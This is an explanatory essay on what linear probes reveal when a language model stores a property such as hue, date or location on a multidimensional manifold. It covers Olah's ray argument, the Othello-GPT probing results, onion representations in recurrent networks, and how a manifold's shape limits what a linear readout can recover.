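# Linear probes and properties that lie on a multidimensional manifold

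## Probes, features and the colour disk

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers train on a neural network's internal states to test whether a weighted sum of the numbers in those states can recover some property of the input. The property can be anything with labels, such as the latitude of a town or whether a phrase names a warm colour. Probes are among the most common tools of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. But a linear probe measures along only one direction, and many properties need more than one. Shades of colour form a wheel, for example, and places on a map need two coordinates.

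### Activations, directions and dot products

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activation. We can picture an activation as an arrow from the origin in a space with one axis per number.

The dot product of two such lists, w·x, multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. For x = (3, 1) and w = (0.8, 0.6), it is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3. Because this w has length one, 3 is also the length of the shadow that x casts on the line through w. The dot product is zero when two arrows are at right angles, or orthogonal, and negative when they point more than 90° apart. A direction is an arrow whose length is ignored. All the points that can be reached by adding multiples of a few directions form a subspace. One direction gives a line,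 two that do not share a line give a plane, and so on.

### How researchers train and score a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method under its present name. At each layer of an image classifier they took the activation h and fitted

softmax(W·h + b)

where W holds one row of weights per class, b holds one constant per class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. The network itself stays frozen. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

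Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, a deep image-recognition network, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent after the last block. Another of their results calls for a little caution, because the random layers of a small digit-recognition network brought a probe's error down from 8 to 2 percent before the network was trained.

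A probe for two classes needs only one weight vector. To build one for "orange", a researcher collects activations from text about orange things and from text about other things (the contrast set), then fits w and b so that w·x + b is positive for orange and negative for the contrast set. The points where w·x + b is zero form a flat boundary at right angles to w.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, trained probes to separate warm from cool colours. They used descriptions such as "dark green" in ten languages and averaged the activations over each description's tokens. At layer 6 of the language model Mistral-7B, accuracy reached 96.7 percent. They put chance at 50 percent, which may be a little low. Their cool hues cover 180° of the colour circle and their warm ones 120°, so if colours were spread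 evenly over both arcs, answering "cool" every time would be right 60 percent of the time, still far below 96.7. But a flat boundary suits this task well because warm and cool divide the circle roughly in half, whereas a single shade covers a narrower part of it.

A regression probe predicts a quantity instead of a class. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) predicted the latitude and longitude of 39,585 places from the activation at the last token of each place's name. They used ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because activations in the Llama-2 models they studied have between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, and a probe with that many weights can memorise much of its training data.

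The usual score for a regression is R² on held-out examples, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing the average gets 0, and anything worse is negative. For the largest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark report 0.911 for places around the world and 0.359 for places within New York City. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer of 256 neurons scored only slightly higher for the world (0.926) and lower for New York (0.312). This is decent evidence that a linear probe can read whatever location information the activations contain.

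Scores like these need reference points. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a floor, the score that some simple part of the input already allows, and a ceiling, the best score that the whole input allows. An R² of 0.6 is a quarter of the way from a floor of 0.5 to a ceiling of 0.9, but four fifths of the way from a floor of 0 to a ceiling of 0.75.

### One direction per feature

A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that the model represents. The picture that most probing work took for granted comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Each feature has one fixed direction and, for any given input, one number that stretches it. When several features are present, their stretched directions add up. For colour this might mean

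x = a₁·W_red + a₂·W_green + a₃·W_blue

with pure orange at a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.5 and a₃ = 0. If the three directions are orthogonal and have length one, the dot product W_green·x gives back exactly 0.5, because the other two terms vanish. A probe for greenness has an easy life in such a model.

One reason to expect features to be directions is that a typical layer begins with a linear function, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in a single step if the feature has its own direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. It lists circular arrangements for days and months, and spirals for the numbers in addition problems, as evidence against the strong version. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026)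 still defends the view that features are directions, and tries to rebuild colour manifolds out of one-dimensional parts.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, acknowledges that it conflated two claims: that every feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly, meaning their vectors add when they occur together and lengthen when they grow stronger. Olah thinks the linear behaviour is what matters, and that features can have it without being one-dimensional.

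### The colour disk

Suppose, then, that a model places every shade on a disk. Hue is the angle, with red at 0°, orange at 30°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation is the distance from the centre, from 0 for grey to 1 for the pure shades on the rim. (Lightness would turn the disk into a solid. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, offers a cylinder or a cube as models of colour.) The disk is an example of a feature manifold: a curve or surface in activation space on which the values of one feature lie, with similar values close together. An activation then has the form

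x = s·φ(z) + other features + noise

Here z is the shade, φ(z) is its point on the manifold, and s ≥ 0 is the intensity, meaning how strongly colour is present in the input. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) write activations as a sum of such terms, one for each feature present, and give every φ(z) length one so that s alone determines the strength. The positive multiples of φ(orange) form a ray that represents orange at every intensity. The older picture is the special case in which φ(z) is constant and only s varies.

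When only hue matters, the rim is enough, and the simplest choice is φ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ), which puts orange at (0.87, 0.50). But if the whole disk lay flat around the origin, half-saturated orange at full intensity and pure orange at half intensity would both land on (0.43, 0.25). No readout of any kind could tell them apart, and grey would coincide with the absence of colour. Adding a constant third coordinate to φ fixes this. With φ(θ, r) = (r cos θ, r sin θ, 1), where r is the saturation, the half-saturated orange lands on (0.43, 0.25, 1) and the half-intensity orange on (0.43, 0.25, 0.5). Dividing each φ by its length would restore the convention of length one without changing any ray.

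All this is an idealisation, though colour names do lie on a rough loop in the text embeddings that Modell and colleagues examined.

### Three meanings of "dimension"

The *width* of an activation is the number of entries in it. The *dimension of the manifold* is the number of coordinates one needs to say where on it a point lies: one for a circle, two for a disk. The *dimension of the subspace* is the number of directions in the smallest subspace that contains the whole manifold. It can be much larger than the dimension of the manifold, because a curve can bend. Take

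φ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) / √3

As θ runs from 0° to 360°, this point traces a closed loop, and θ alone fixes its position. But none of the six waves is a linear combination of the others, so no five-dimensional subspace can contain the loop. For a model as wide as the smallest Llama-2, the counts are as follows.

| Hypothetical feature | Width | Dimension of the manifold | Dimension of the subspace |
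|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed direction | 4,096 | 0 (a single point) | 1 |
| Hue circle, flat | 4,096 | 1 | 2 |
| Colour disk with the constant third coordinate | 4,096 | 2 | 3 |
| Hue circle, bent as above | 4,096 | 1 | 6 |

The feature in the top row is usually called one-dimensional because people count its intensity, which moves the point along its ray. The row gives zero because that count excludes intensity.

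Modell and colleagues suggest that a network bends the hue circle through six dimensions because this lets the next layer compute more functions of hue. A linear readout of a flat circle can only produce a wave with one peak per turn. The bent circle also supplies waves with two and three peaks, which a weighted sum can combine into other functions of hue.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

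Colour has to share the activation with everything else the model represents, and there may be far more features than dimensions. In superposition, a model stores more features than there are dimensions by using directions or subspaces that are almost orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the networks kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the networks kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature at strength 1 also produces a reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbour. This crosstalk, or interference, is lower in wide activations because the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the width. *How Many Features Can a Language Model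 Store* (2026) argues mathematically that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons even if later layers must read them linearly.

For a probe, the consequence shows up on taking the dot product of w with the whole activation:

w·x = s·(w·φ(z)) + w·(other features) + w·noise

The middle term stays small if the other features are rare and w lies in a subspace almost orthogonal to theirs. This is roughly how Modell and colleagues explain why linear probes work.

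A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and how to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. The dictionaries now run to millions of entries, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) raises the concern that manifolds could disrupt the way SAEs improve as they grow. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) identify two ways for an SAE to capture a manifold. A small group of directions can span all of it, as three would for the colour disk, or many separate directions can each cover one patch, such as the oranges or the teals. In practice, they find that SAEs use an untidy mixture of both.

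### What has a probe for "orange" found?

Suppose a model arranges its colours on a disk, and a probe for "orange" scores well on held-out text. If the probe consists of a single vector w and a constant, while colour takes up two, three or six dimensions, what has the probe detected?

Olah answers that the probe has found something real, a direction through orange whose meaning is fixed whatever the shape of the manifold around it. A second answer, with much of its support from Modell's work, is that the model represents the whole manifold and the probe gives one of many linear views of it. The sceptical answer, which builds on the limitations that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews, is that a good score shows only that a weighted sum of the activations can recover "orange", not whether the model ever uses that sum.

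## The case that a probe finds a real direction inside a manifold

Olah's answer is in a short July 2024 note in the *Circuits Updates*, where Anthropic publishes informal ideas and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The note responds to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), a paper about features that need more than one dimension, such as the circle on which language models arrange the days of the week. Such features seem to undermine much of the evidence that features are directions, including most successful linear probes. Olah replies that this evidence was about something other than one-dimensionality.

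### What "linear" has to mean

The linear behaviour that Olah wants to keep consists of two conditions.

*Composition as addition* means when two features occur together, the activation contains the sum of the vectors each would contribute alone. If "orange" contributes u and "written in French" contributes v, the activation for a French sentence about something orange contains u + v. *Intensity as scaling* means a feature present s times as strongly contributes a vector s times as long.

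Neither condition mentions dimension, so a whole colour disk can satisfy both. For addition to work, it is enough that the disk lies in a subspace orthogonal, or almost orthogonal, to those of other features. (Olah adds that the strictly necessary condition is more complicated.)

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a reading of intensity that also works for properties without degrees, in which the vector's length reflects how much evidence the input gives for the property, or how salient the input makes it for predicting the next token. "Orange" would then have a high intensity in a sentence about choosing paint and a lower one in a story that mentions a traffic cone in passing.

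Olah also considers a third condition, that a feature should be "almost linearly readable", meaning that some linear function should return its intensity with only a little noise. This follows from the other two conditions for well-separated one-dimensional features, but it may not for manifolds, and Olah is unsure whether it belongs in the definition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* makes the same distinction between features that a model embeds linearly and features that a later layer can decode linearly. If at most k of m features are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough to store them when the decoder may be non-linear, but linear decoding is an additional requirement.

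In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 words occur in a stretch of text. The compression step is a single matrix, so both of Olah's conditions, addition and scaling, hold exactly. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words (at a threshold of 0.5 on the paper's score). Recovering another 4,073 words required a non-linear step that sets negative values to zero. A linear probe can therefore miss most of the readable features in a representation that satisfies both conditions.

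### From points to rays

On the colour disk with its constant third coordinate, pure orange is at φ(orange) = (0.87, 0.50, 1). If intensity is represented by scaling this vector, every point on its ray represents the same shade, only weaker or stronger.

A probe can measure position along that ray. The squared length of φ(orange) is 0.75 + 0.25 + 1 = 2, so we can choose w = φ(orange)/2 and get

w·(s·φ(orange)) = s

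The probe returns 0.5, 1 and 2 for orange at half, full and double strength, and adding a feature from an orthogonal subspace doesn't change these readings. As long as orange is the only shade that appears, this case is indistinguishable from the older picture, in which orange is a feature with its own direction.

The argument depends on the researcher choosing the property in advance. Specifying a colour takes several numbers, but a probe for orange measures only how strongly orange is present, which takes one. Olah describes a multidimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, each "locked on" to the meaning of one point.

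This works only if different shades lie on different rays, which is why the disk needed its third coordinate. A change of shade must turn the vector, while a change of intensity lengthens or shortens it. As intensity falls to zero, the whole manifold shrinks to a point. A bias can shift this point away from the origin, but a probe's constant b can absorb the shift.

Olah grants that the rays aren't privileged. Hues of 30° and 31° each have a ray, and nothing in the geometry makes the first special. The ray for orange is real in the sense that the model's vectors for orange lie on it, but only the researcher's label distinguishes it from the other rays. A good orange probe therefore doesn't show that the model has a separate part for orange.

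Olah also points out that neighbouring rays are nearly parallel. Red and orange are 30° apart in hue, but their rays on our disk are only 21° apart because they share the constant coordinate. He suspects that models bend manifolds into extra dimensions to spread such neighbours out. If so, what looks like noise beyond the first few principal components (the directions of greatest variation) may be essential to the geometry. The hue circle bent through six dimensions is an example of such a manifold.

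He is "not at all confident" that these definitions will last. But *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, the paper that prompted the note, agrees with the two-part reading and counts its own multidimensional features as linear.

### The Othello exchange

The evidence that Olah wants to keep includes an exchange about Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip the ones they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, with no description of the board, until it could continue a game with legal moves. Probes could still recover the board's state from the model's activations, but non-linear probes worked much better than linear ones. The model therefore seemed to represent the board in a form that linear probes could not recover.

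In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but relabeled each square by whether it held a disc of the player to move ("mine"), a disc of the opponent ("yours") or nothing.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
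| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe on a randomly initialised network got no higher than 37 percent.

We would expect this jump if the model stores two values, m and t, as directions. Here m is +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and t is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m·t = 1, so black discs are at (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each color occupies opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates black from white. A linear probe can therefore read "mine" but not "black". A probe for color can still tell empty squares from full ones, which is presumably how it got to 75 percent.

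Nanda and colleagues then tested the directions by adding them to the activations. To flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", they pushed the activation at every layer towards "mine" and checked whether the model's top predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. Without the push, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors over 1,000 test positions. The push reduced this to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 achieved with the earlier, much more elaborate non-linear method. Erasing a disc worked even better, with 0.02 errors.

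Other work supports this. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that accuracies for "mine" and "yours" rose from 90.8 to 99.5 percent across the layers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) concluded that seven different language models learn the board layout.

In Olah's reading, the exchange shows that a property fixed in advance has a direction, and that adding the direction adds the property. That holds whether or not the direction belongs to a larger manifold, so the I-versus-you directions in Othello-GPT remain good evidence for linear behaviour. They are weaker evidence about colour, because a square has three distinct states, whereas a hue shades into its neighbours on both sides.

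The exchange also shows how much a claim of linearity depends on the labels. Elhage and colleagues had already remarked that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers to be the features. Lee and colleagues worry that this makes the hypothesis too easy to defend, because someone can redefine the feature after any failure. They want anyone who claims linearity to specify the model, layer, feature and data beforehand. This is a reasonable demand for a probe, because a researcher who tries several definitions of "orange" until one works has shown less than one who started with that definition.

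### Does the architecture force fixed directions?

Olah argues that a manifold can contain usable directions. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, a manifold must contain them. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and some components that read this total are linear. One is the part of an attention head that determines what information the head copies from one token to another. Another is the unembedding, the final matrix that turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

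They call a feature "communicable" if it takes the same value in at least two contexts and if a linear component can recover it. The second requirement means that there is a vector w such that

w·h(c) = g(value of the feature in c)

for every context c, where h(c) is the activation and g is some function. The proof is then short. If two contexts share a value, w·h(c₁) = w·h(c₂), so the difference between the two activations is orthogonal to w. Whatever w can read about the feature must therefore lie in a subspace that does not depend on the context.

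The argument is valid, but its definition assumes a linear readout, and it then concludes that the information lies where that readout can recover it. This doesn't show whether the model reads "orange" with a linear component, which is what we wanted to know. The definition also places few limits on the function g. Read literally, it allows g to be a constant, in which case w = 0 makes any recurring feature communicable. Even a sensible g may give the same output for many values of the feature. For example, a component that reads the cosine of the hue returns the same number for 30° and 330°, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two can be told apart.

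Intensity is also in tension with the definition, which requires the same readout in every context where the feature has the same value. If orange contributes s·φ(orange), where s is the intensity, the readout is s·(w·φ(orange)), which changes with s. A later corollary in the paper lets the length vary between contexts, which is hard to reconcile with the exact equality in the definition unless intensity counts as part of the value.

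Going from a subspace to a single direction requires a further argument. Saurez and colleagues argue that a feature with K values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, which gives one direction for a yes-or-no feature. In their proof, they represent each value by a single point and claim that the points are linearly separable only if they are affinely independent (four points, for example, must not all lie in one plane). This condition is too strict, because a straight line can separate any corner of a square from the other three even though all four lie in a plane. The bound still holds as an upper limit, but it gives little information about a class like "not orange", which contains most of the disk. The paper does not settle when the subspace reduces to one direction.

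Its experiments are more interesting than the theorem. In one, the team trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the usual linear output with a small non-linear network. This network reached about 95 percent accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20. In some runs the model arranged its numbers on a circle anyway, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. So a non-linear reader really does permit representations that a linear probe can't read. (With a linear output the comparison is almost automatic, since the output layer is then itself a linear probe.)

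That result also counts against the case, because researchers usually probe middle layers, and non-linear parts of later layers read from those too. Lee and colleagues note a similar mismatch between earlier theory and experiments. The proofs of linear structure cover only the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

A second experiment gives more direct support for directions with a fixed meaning. Saurez and colleagues took the activation for a word such as "France", subtracted the average over the countries in the test, and used the result as a probe for descriptions like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Without any training on descriptions, this method chose the right one of five countries 83 percent of the time in LLaMA3-8B. With six emotions, it was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. Both results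 come from the best-scoring attention head for each task, which inflates them somewhat.

### When length encodes something else

The ray argument needs length to mean intensity, and there are networks in which it doesn't.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that encode whether something is present from features that encode a value. Suppose that a direction encodes the cosine of the hue. Orange, at 30°, gives 0.87. Halving this gives 0.43, which is the cosine of about 64°, a yellow. Doubling it gives 1.73, which is not the cosine of any angle. Similarly, halving the value along a latitude direction, like those that Gurnee and Tegmark's probes found, changes 60° north to 30° north, which is a different place rather than a fainter version of the same place.

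Networks compute with such values. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate subspace reduced the network's accuracy from 97.9 to 93.2 percent, while removing that subspace reduced it to 22.4 percent.

This is consistent with Olah's picture if the coordinates are components of φ(z) and intensity scales the whole vector. Prieto and colleagues raise a similar possibility for cities in language models. But a latitude probe would then measure latitude times intensity, so it would be accurate only if intensity hardly varied across its examples.

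Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) report a more radical case in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time into a single state, to repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks stored each symbol along its own direction, which was the same at every position, and recorded the position in the vector's length. The researchers call these states onion representations because the network has to peel off the largest layer before it can read the next.

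A made-up example with two symbols shows how this affects a linear probe. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and let the first symbol have length 1 and the second length 0.1.

| Sequence | State | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| bb | (0, 1.1) | b |
| ba | (0.1, 1) | a |
| ab | (1, 0.1) | b |
| aa | (1.1, 0) | a |

All four states lie on one straight line, and the second symbol alternates between b and a along it, so no linear probe can read that symbol. The vectors still add, so composition as addition holds. But a short b vector means "b came second", whereas under Olah's condition it would mean "weakly b".

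Csordás and colleagues tested the idea by editing the networks' states. In networks with 64 dimensions, swapping a symbol in a linear subspace assigned to its position never produced the intended sequence, but adding the difference between two symbols' vectors at the right scale worked 87 percent of the time. Both linear and ordinary non-linear probes failed on these states. Networks with 1,024 dimensions did use a separate linear subspace for each position, and the linear edit worked every time. The small networks had too few dimensions to give every symbol at every position its own independent direction, which would have required about 300. The team suspects that transformers could learn something similar but did not test this. The result refutes the claim that networks must follow intensity as scaling, though it remains quite possible that large language models mostly do.

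One direction can also carry two features. A small text classifier, built as a teaching puzzle, had to detect eight properties of short texts, including whether they mentioned food and whether they mentioned a country. In one of its hidden layers, a text's position along a single axis encoded both. Texts that mentioned food had positive positions and the rest had negative ones, while texts that mentioned a country were close to zero on either side. A linear probe for "country" scored 0.487 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Squaring the position along the food axis raised the score to 0.976.

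Both of Olah's conditions fail here. Mentioning a country moves a text about food down the axis and any other text up it, so no single vector represents "country", and moving further along the axis eventually removes the country again. The puzzle's creator may have hidden the feature there deliberately, so the case provides little evidence about how often such arrangements arise. But because of it, a failed linear probe is poor evidence that a property is missing.

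### From a direction to a readout

Suppose none of this happens with colour, and the disk obeys addition and scaling without noise. The probe w = φ(orange)/2 gives 1 for orange and 0.93 for red when each is at full strength, but red at strength 1.1 gives 1.03, which is higher than the reading for full-strength orange. The ray argument establishes that orange has a direction and that a probe can measure how far along it an orange input lies, but not that a high reading means orange, because the probe also responds to every shade whose ray lies close by. Whether a different weight vector and a well-chosen constant can exclude those shades depends on the shape of the manifold.

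## The case that the manifold, not the direction, is what the model represents

Those who put the manifold first argue that its shape is the main thing to find out, and that a probe for orange gives only one view of it. A probe for "warm" trained on the same activations might succeed just as well with a different weight vector. Neither vector would show where the model places teal, or how far teal lies from green. In *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, the interpretability company Goodfire compares the directions in an SAE's dictionary to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. Its *The world inside neural networks* calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". The existence of curves is well supported, but it is harder to show that a model represents colour *by* such a curve, so that a probe direction is only a slice of it.

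### Features as spaces with distances

Modell and colleagues define a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between every two of them. Years form an interval, and the distance between two years is the number of years between them. Hues form a circle on which we measure distance the shorter way round, so 350° and 10° are 20° apart. A property that is either present or absent has only one value. This definition doesn't refer to neural networks, so we can compare the feature as people understand it with its arrangement in activation space.

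The *continuous correspondence hypothesis* holds that each value z of a feature has exactly one unit vector φ(z), that different values have different vectors, and that φ(z) changes continuously with z. If this is right, the manifold has the same topology as the feature, so an interval becomes a curve with two ends and a circle becomes a closed loop. The curve may still stretch and bend, so equal steps in hue need not cover equal distances.

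A further hypothesis deals with distance. For nearby values z and z′, it makes cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) depend only on the distance d between the values:

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²), where g′(0) < 0

The condition on g′(0) means that similarity falls as the values move apart. From the two hypotheses, Modell and colleagues prove that

length of a path on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the same path in the feature

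The proof adds up the lengths of short steps along a path. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. When d is small, the cosine similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the straight-line distance is about √(−2g′(0))·d. The same factor applies to every step, so it also applies to the length of the whole path.

The flat hue circle and the one bent through six dimensions both satisfy the theorem. On the flat circle the similarity is cos d, or about 1 − d²/2 with d in radians, so the factor is 1. On the bent circle it is (cos d + cos 2d + cos 3d)/3, or about 1 − 7d²/3, so the factor is √(14/3) ≈ 2.16. Each step in hue covers more than twice the distance it does on the flat circle, but equal steps still cover equal distances. The theorem measures distance along the manifold because straight-line distance can misorder pairs of hues. On the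 bent circle, two hues 90° apart have a similarity of −0.33, while two hues 120° apart have a higher similarity of 0.

### The loop of colour names

Modell and colleagues looked for these shapes in text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that turns a text into one vector with 3,072 entries and length one. They took colour names and the matching screen colours from a survey by the webcomic XKCD, and put each name into the prompt "The color of the object is [name]. What color is the object?" They left out colours with a saturation below 0.4 or a brightness above 0.8, names that did not obviously refer to a colour (such as fruits and gemstones), and a few other outliers.

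The embeddings form a rough loop when plotted along their first three principal components. The loop follows the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. To measure distance along the loop, the team linked each point to its nearest neighbours and found the shortest route through the links. They did the same for the days of the year, where these distances had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. For colours, they claim only that such a match is "weakly plausible".

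The colour loop therefore supports the first hypothesis better than the one about distance. The plot leaves out dull colours, which make up the inner part of the colour disk, so we can't tell from it whether the model uses a disk or only a ring.

Their strongest quantitative results come from the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early language model, after an SAE had isolated the part of the activation that encodes the year. The order of the years along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances did not match because recent years lay too far apart. When the team replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation between distances reached 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, which is plausible for a model trained on text that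 discusses recent years in more detail. But the team chose this scale after the simpler one had failed, which is the kind of redefinition that Lee and colleagues worry about.

### Why text produces such shapes

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the curves to how often words occur near one another. The paper starts with word embeddings, an older kind of model that learns one fixed vector per word from these co-occurrences alone. Its main assumption is that, after adjusting for how common each word is, the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them. January and March would then co-occur as much as June and August do. The paper calls this translation symmetry because shifting both months by the same amount leaves their co-occurrence unchanged.

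The vectors of such a model are, up to scaling, the main eigenvectors of a normalised table of co-occurrences. (An eigenvector is a pattern that the table only rescales.) When every entry in the table depends only on the distance around a circle, the eigenvectors are waves. A month at position x, with x running from −1 to 1 over the year, then has a vector proportional to

(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

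This is our bent hue circle again, except that the waves differ in size. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate set by a width σ, then for a large number of evenly spaced words

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

With σ = 1, the second wave is 52 percent as large as the first, and the third is 35 percent. The first two principal components therefore show a plain circle, and the later ones add ripples to it. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve with slightly different waves. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

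They then removed every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia table. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (This plot leaves out "May" because the word is ambiguous.) Many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so co-occurrences with other words still place the months in order. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

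This weakens one argument for the manifold view. Modell and colleagues suggested that networks bend their manifolds so that the next layer can compute more functions. But manifolds also bend in word embeddings, which have no next layer. The bends in a language model could therefore start as a by-product of its training text, whether or not later layers use them. However, the proofs cover only word embeddings, and a language model can reshape the manifolds it starts with. For example, when the context makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer.

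### The shape fixes what a linear probe can read

The best argument for the manifold view doesn't depend on where the shape comes from. Any manifold in a d-dimensional subspace has the form

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

where the u's are fixed directions and the f's are ordinary functions of the value. For the flat hue circle there are two directions, and the functions are cos θ and sin θ. At full intensity, and ignoring the other features, a probe's output is

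w·φ(z) + b = (w·u₁)f₁(z) + … + (w·u_d)f_d(z) + b

Training can change only b and the numbers w·u₁ to w·u_d. The *response curve*, which is the probe's output plotted against the true value of the feature, must therefore be a weighted sum of f₁ to f_d plus a constant, and some choice of w and b produces each such sum. The shape of the manifold determines the whole set of possible response curves, whereas a successful probe shows that one particular curve is in that set.

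Take release dates from 1950 to 2020 and let z run from 0 to 1 over that period. If the model places them on a straight line, φ(z) = z·u₁, the response curve is a straight line too. A probe can then separate early works from late ones but can't give its highest output to works from 1985. Now bend the line into a parabola:

φ(z) = z·u₁ + z²·u₂

A linear probe can now read z, z² and any weighted sum of the two. With weights of 1 and −1, it returns z − z², which is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle, at 1985. Subtracting 0.2 gives a probe that is positive for works from about 1969 to 2000 and negative for the rest. More directions could add z³ and higher powers. Modell and colleagues note that p + 2 dimensions are enough to make all polynomials up to degree p readable while keeping every vector at length one.

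A linear probe can also predict a coordinate fairly well when the model has no direction set aside for it, so a successful probe doesn't show that such a direction exists. Take the hue angle θ, measured from −180° to 180°. On a flat circle, no direction encodes θ, because it jumps from 180° to −180° where the circle closes. The best linear probe gives a multiple of sin θ, with an R² of 6/π² ≈ 0.61 when the hues are spread evenly. On the circle bent through six dimensions, the probe can add sine waves with two and three peaks, which raises the R² to about 0.83.

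Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under translation symmetry, if a probe uses only the r largest components, the squared error of the best linear readout shrinks roughly as 1/r for a property with one coordinate, such as the date, and as 1/√r for one with two, such as a place on a map. Halving the error takes twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places. The probe approximates the coordinate by adding waves. Linear probes recovered years from the Wikipedia word embeddings this way, which suggests that Gurnee and Tegmark's space and time probes might have done the same.

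In practice, the size of each bend also matters. If the second term of the parabola were 0.1z²·u₂, a probe would need a weight ten times as large to read z², which would also multiply any noise along u₂ by ten. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) develops a theory of how a manifold's geometry relates to the efficiency of linear regression. Intensity matters too, because s multiplies w·φ(z) but not b, so a threshold that isolates the years around 1985 at full intensity may miss them at half intensity.

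### A family of probes along the curve

Recovering the whole shape takes more than one probe. In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) propose *linear field probing*, which assigns a probe vector Ψ(z) to every value z of the feature. For a given activation x, the dot product x·Ψ(z) is a function over all these values. For colour, this function would give a score for every shade instead of a single score for orange. They prove that the geometry of the vectors Ψ(z) fully determines which functions the model represents linearly.

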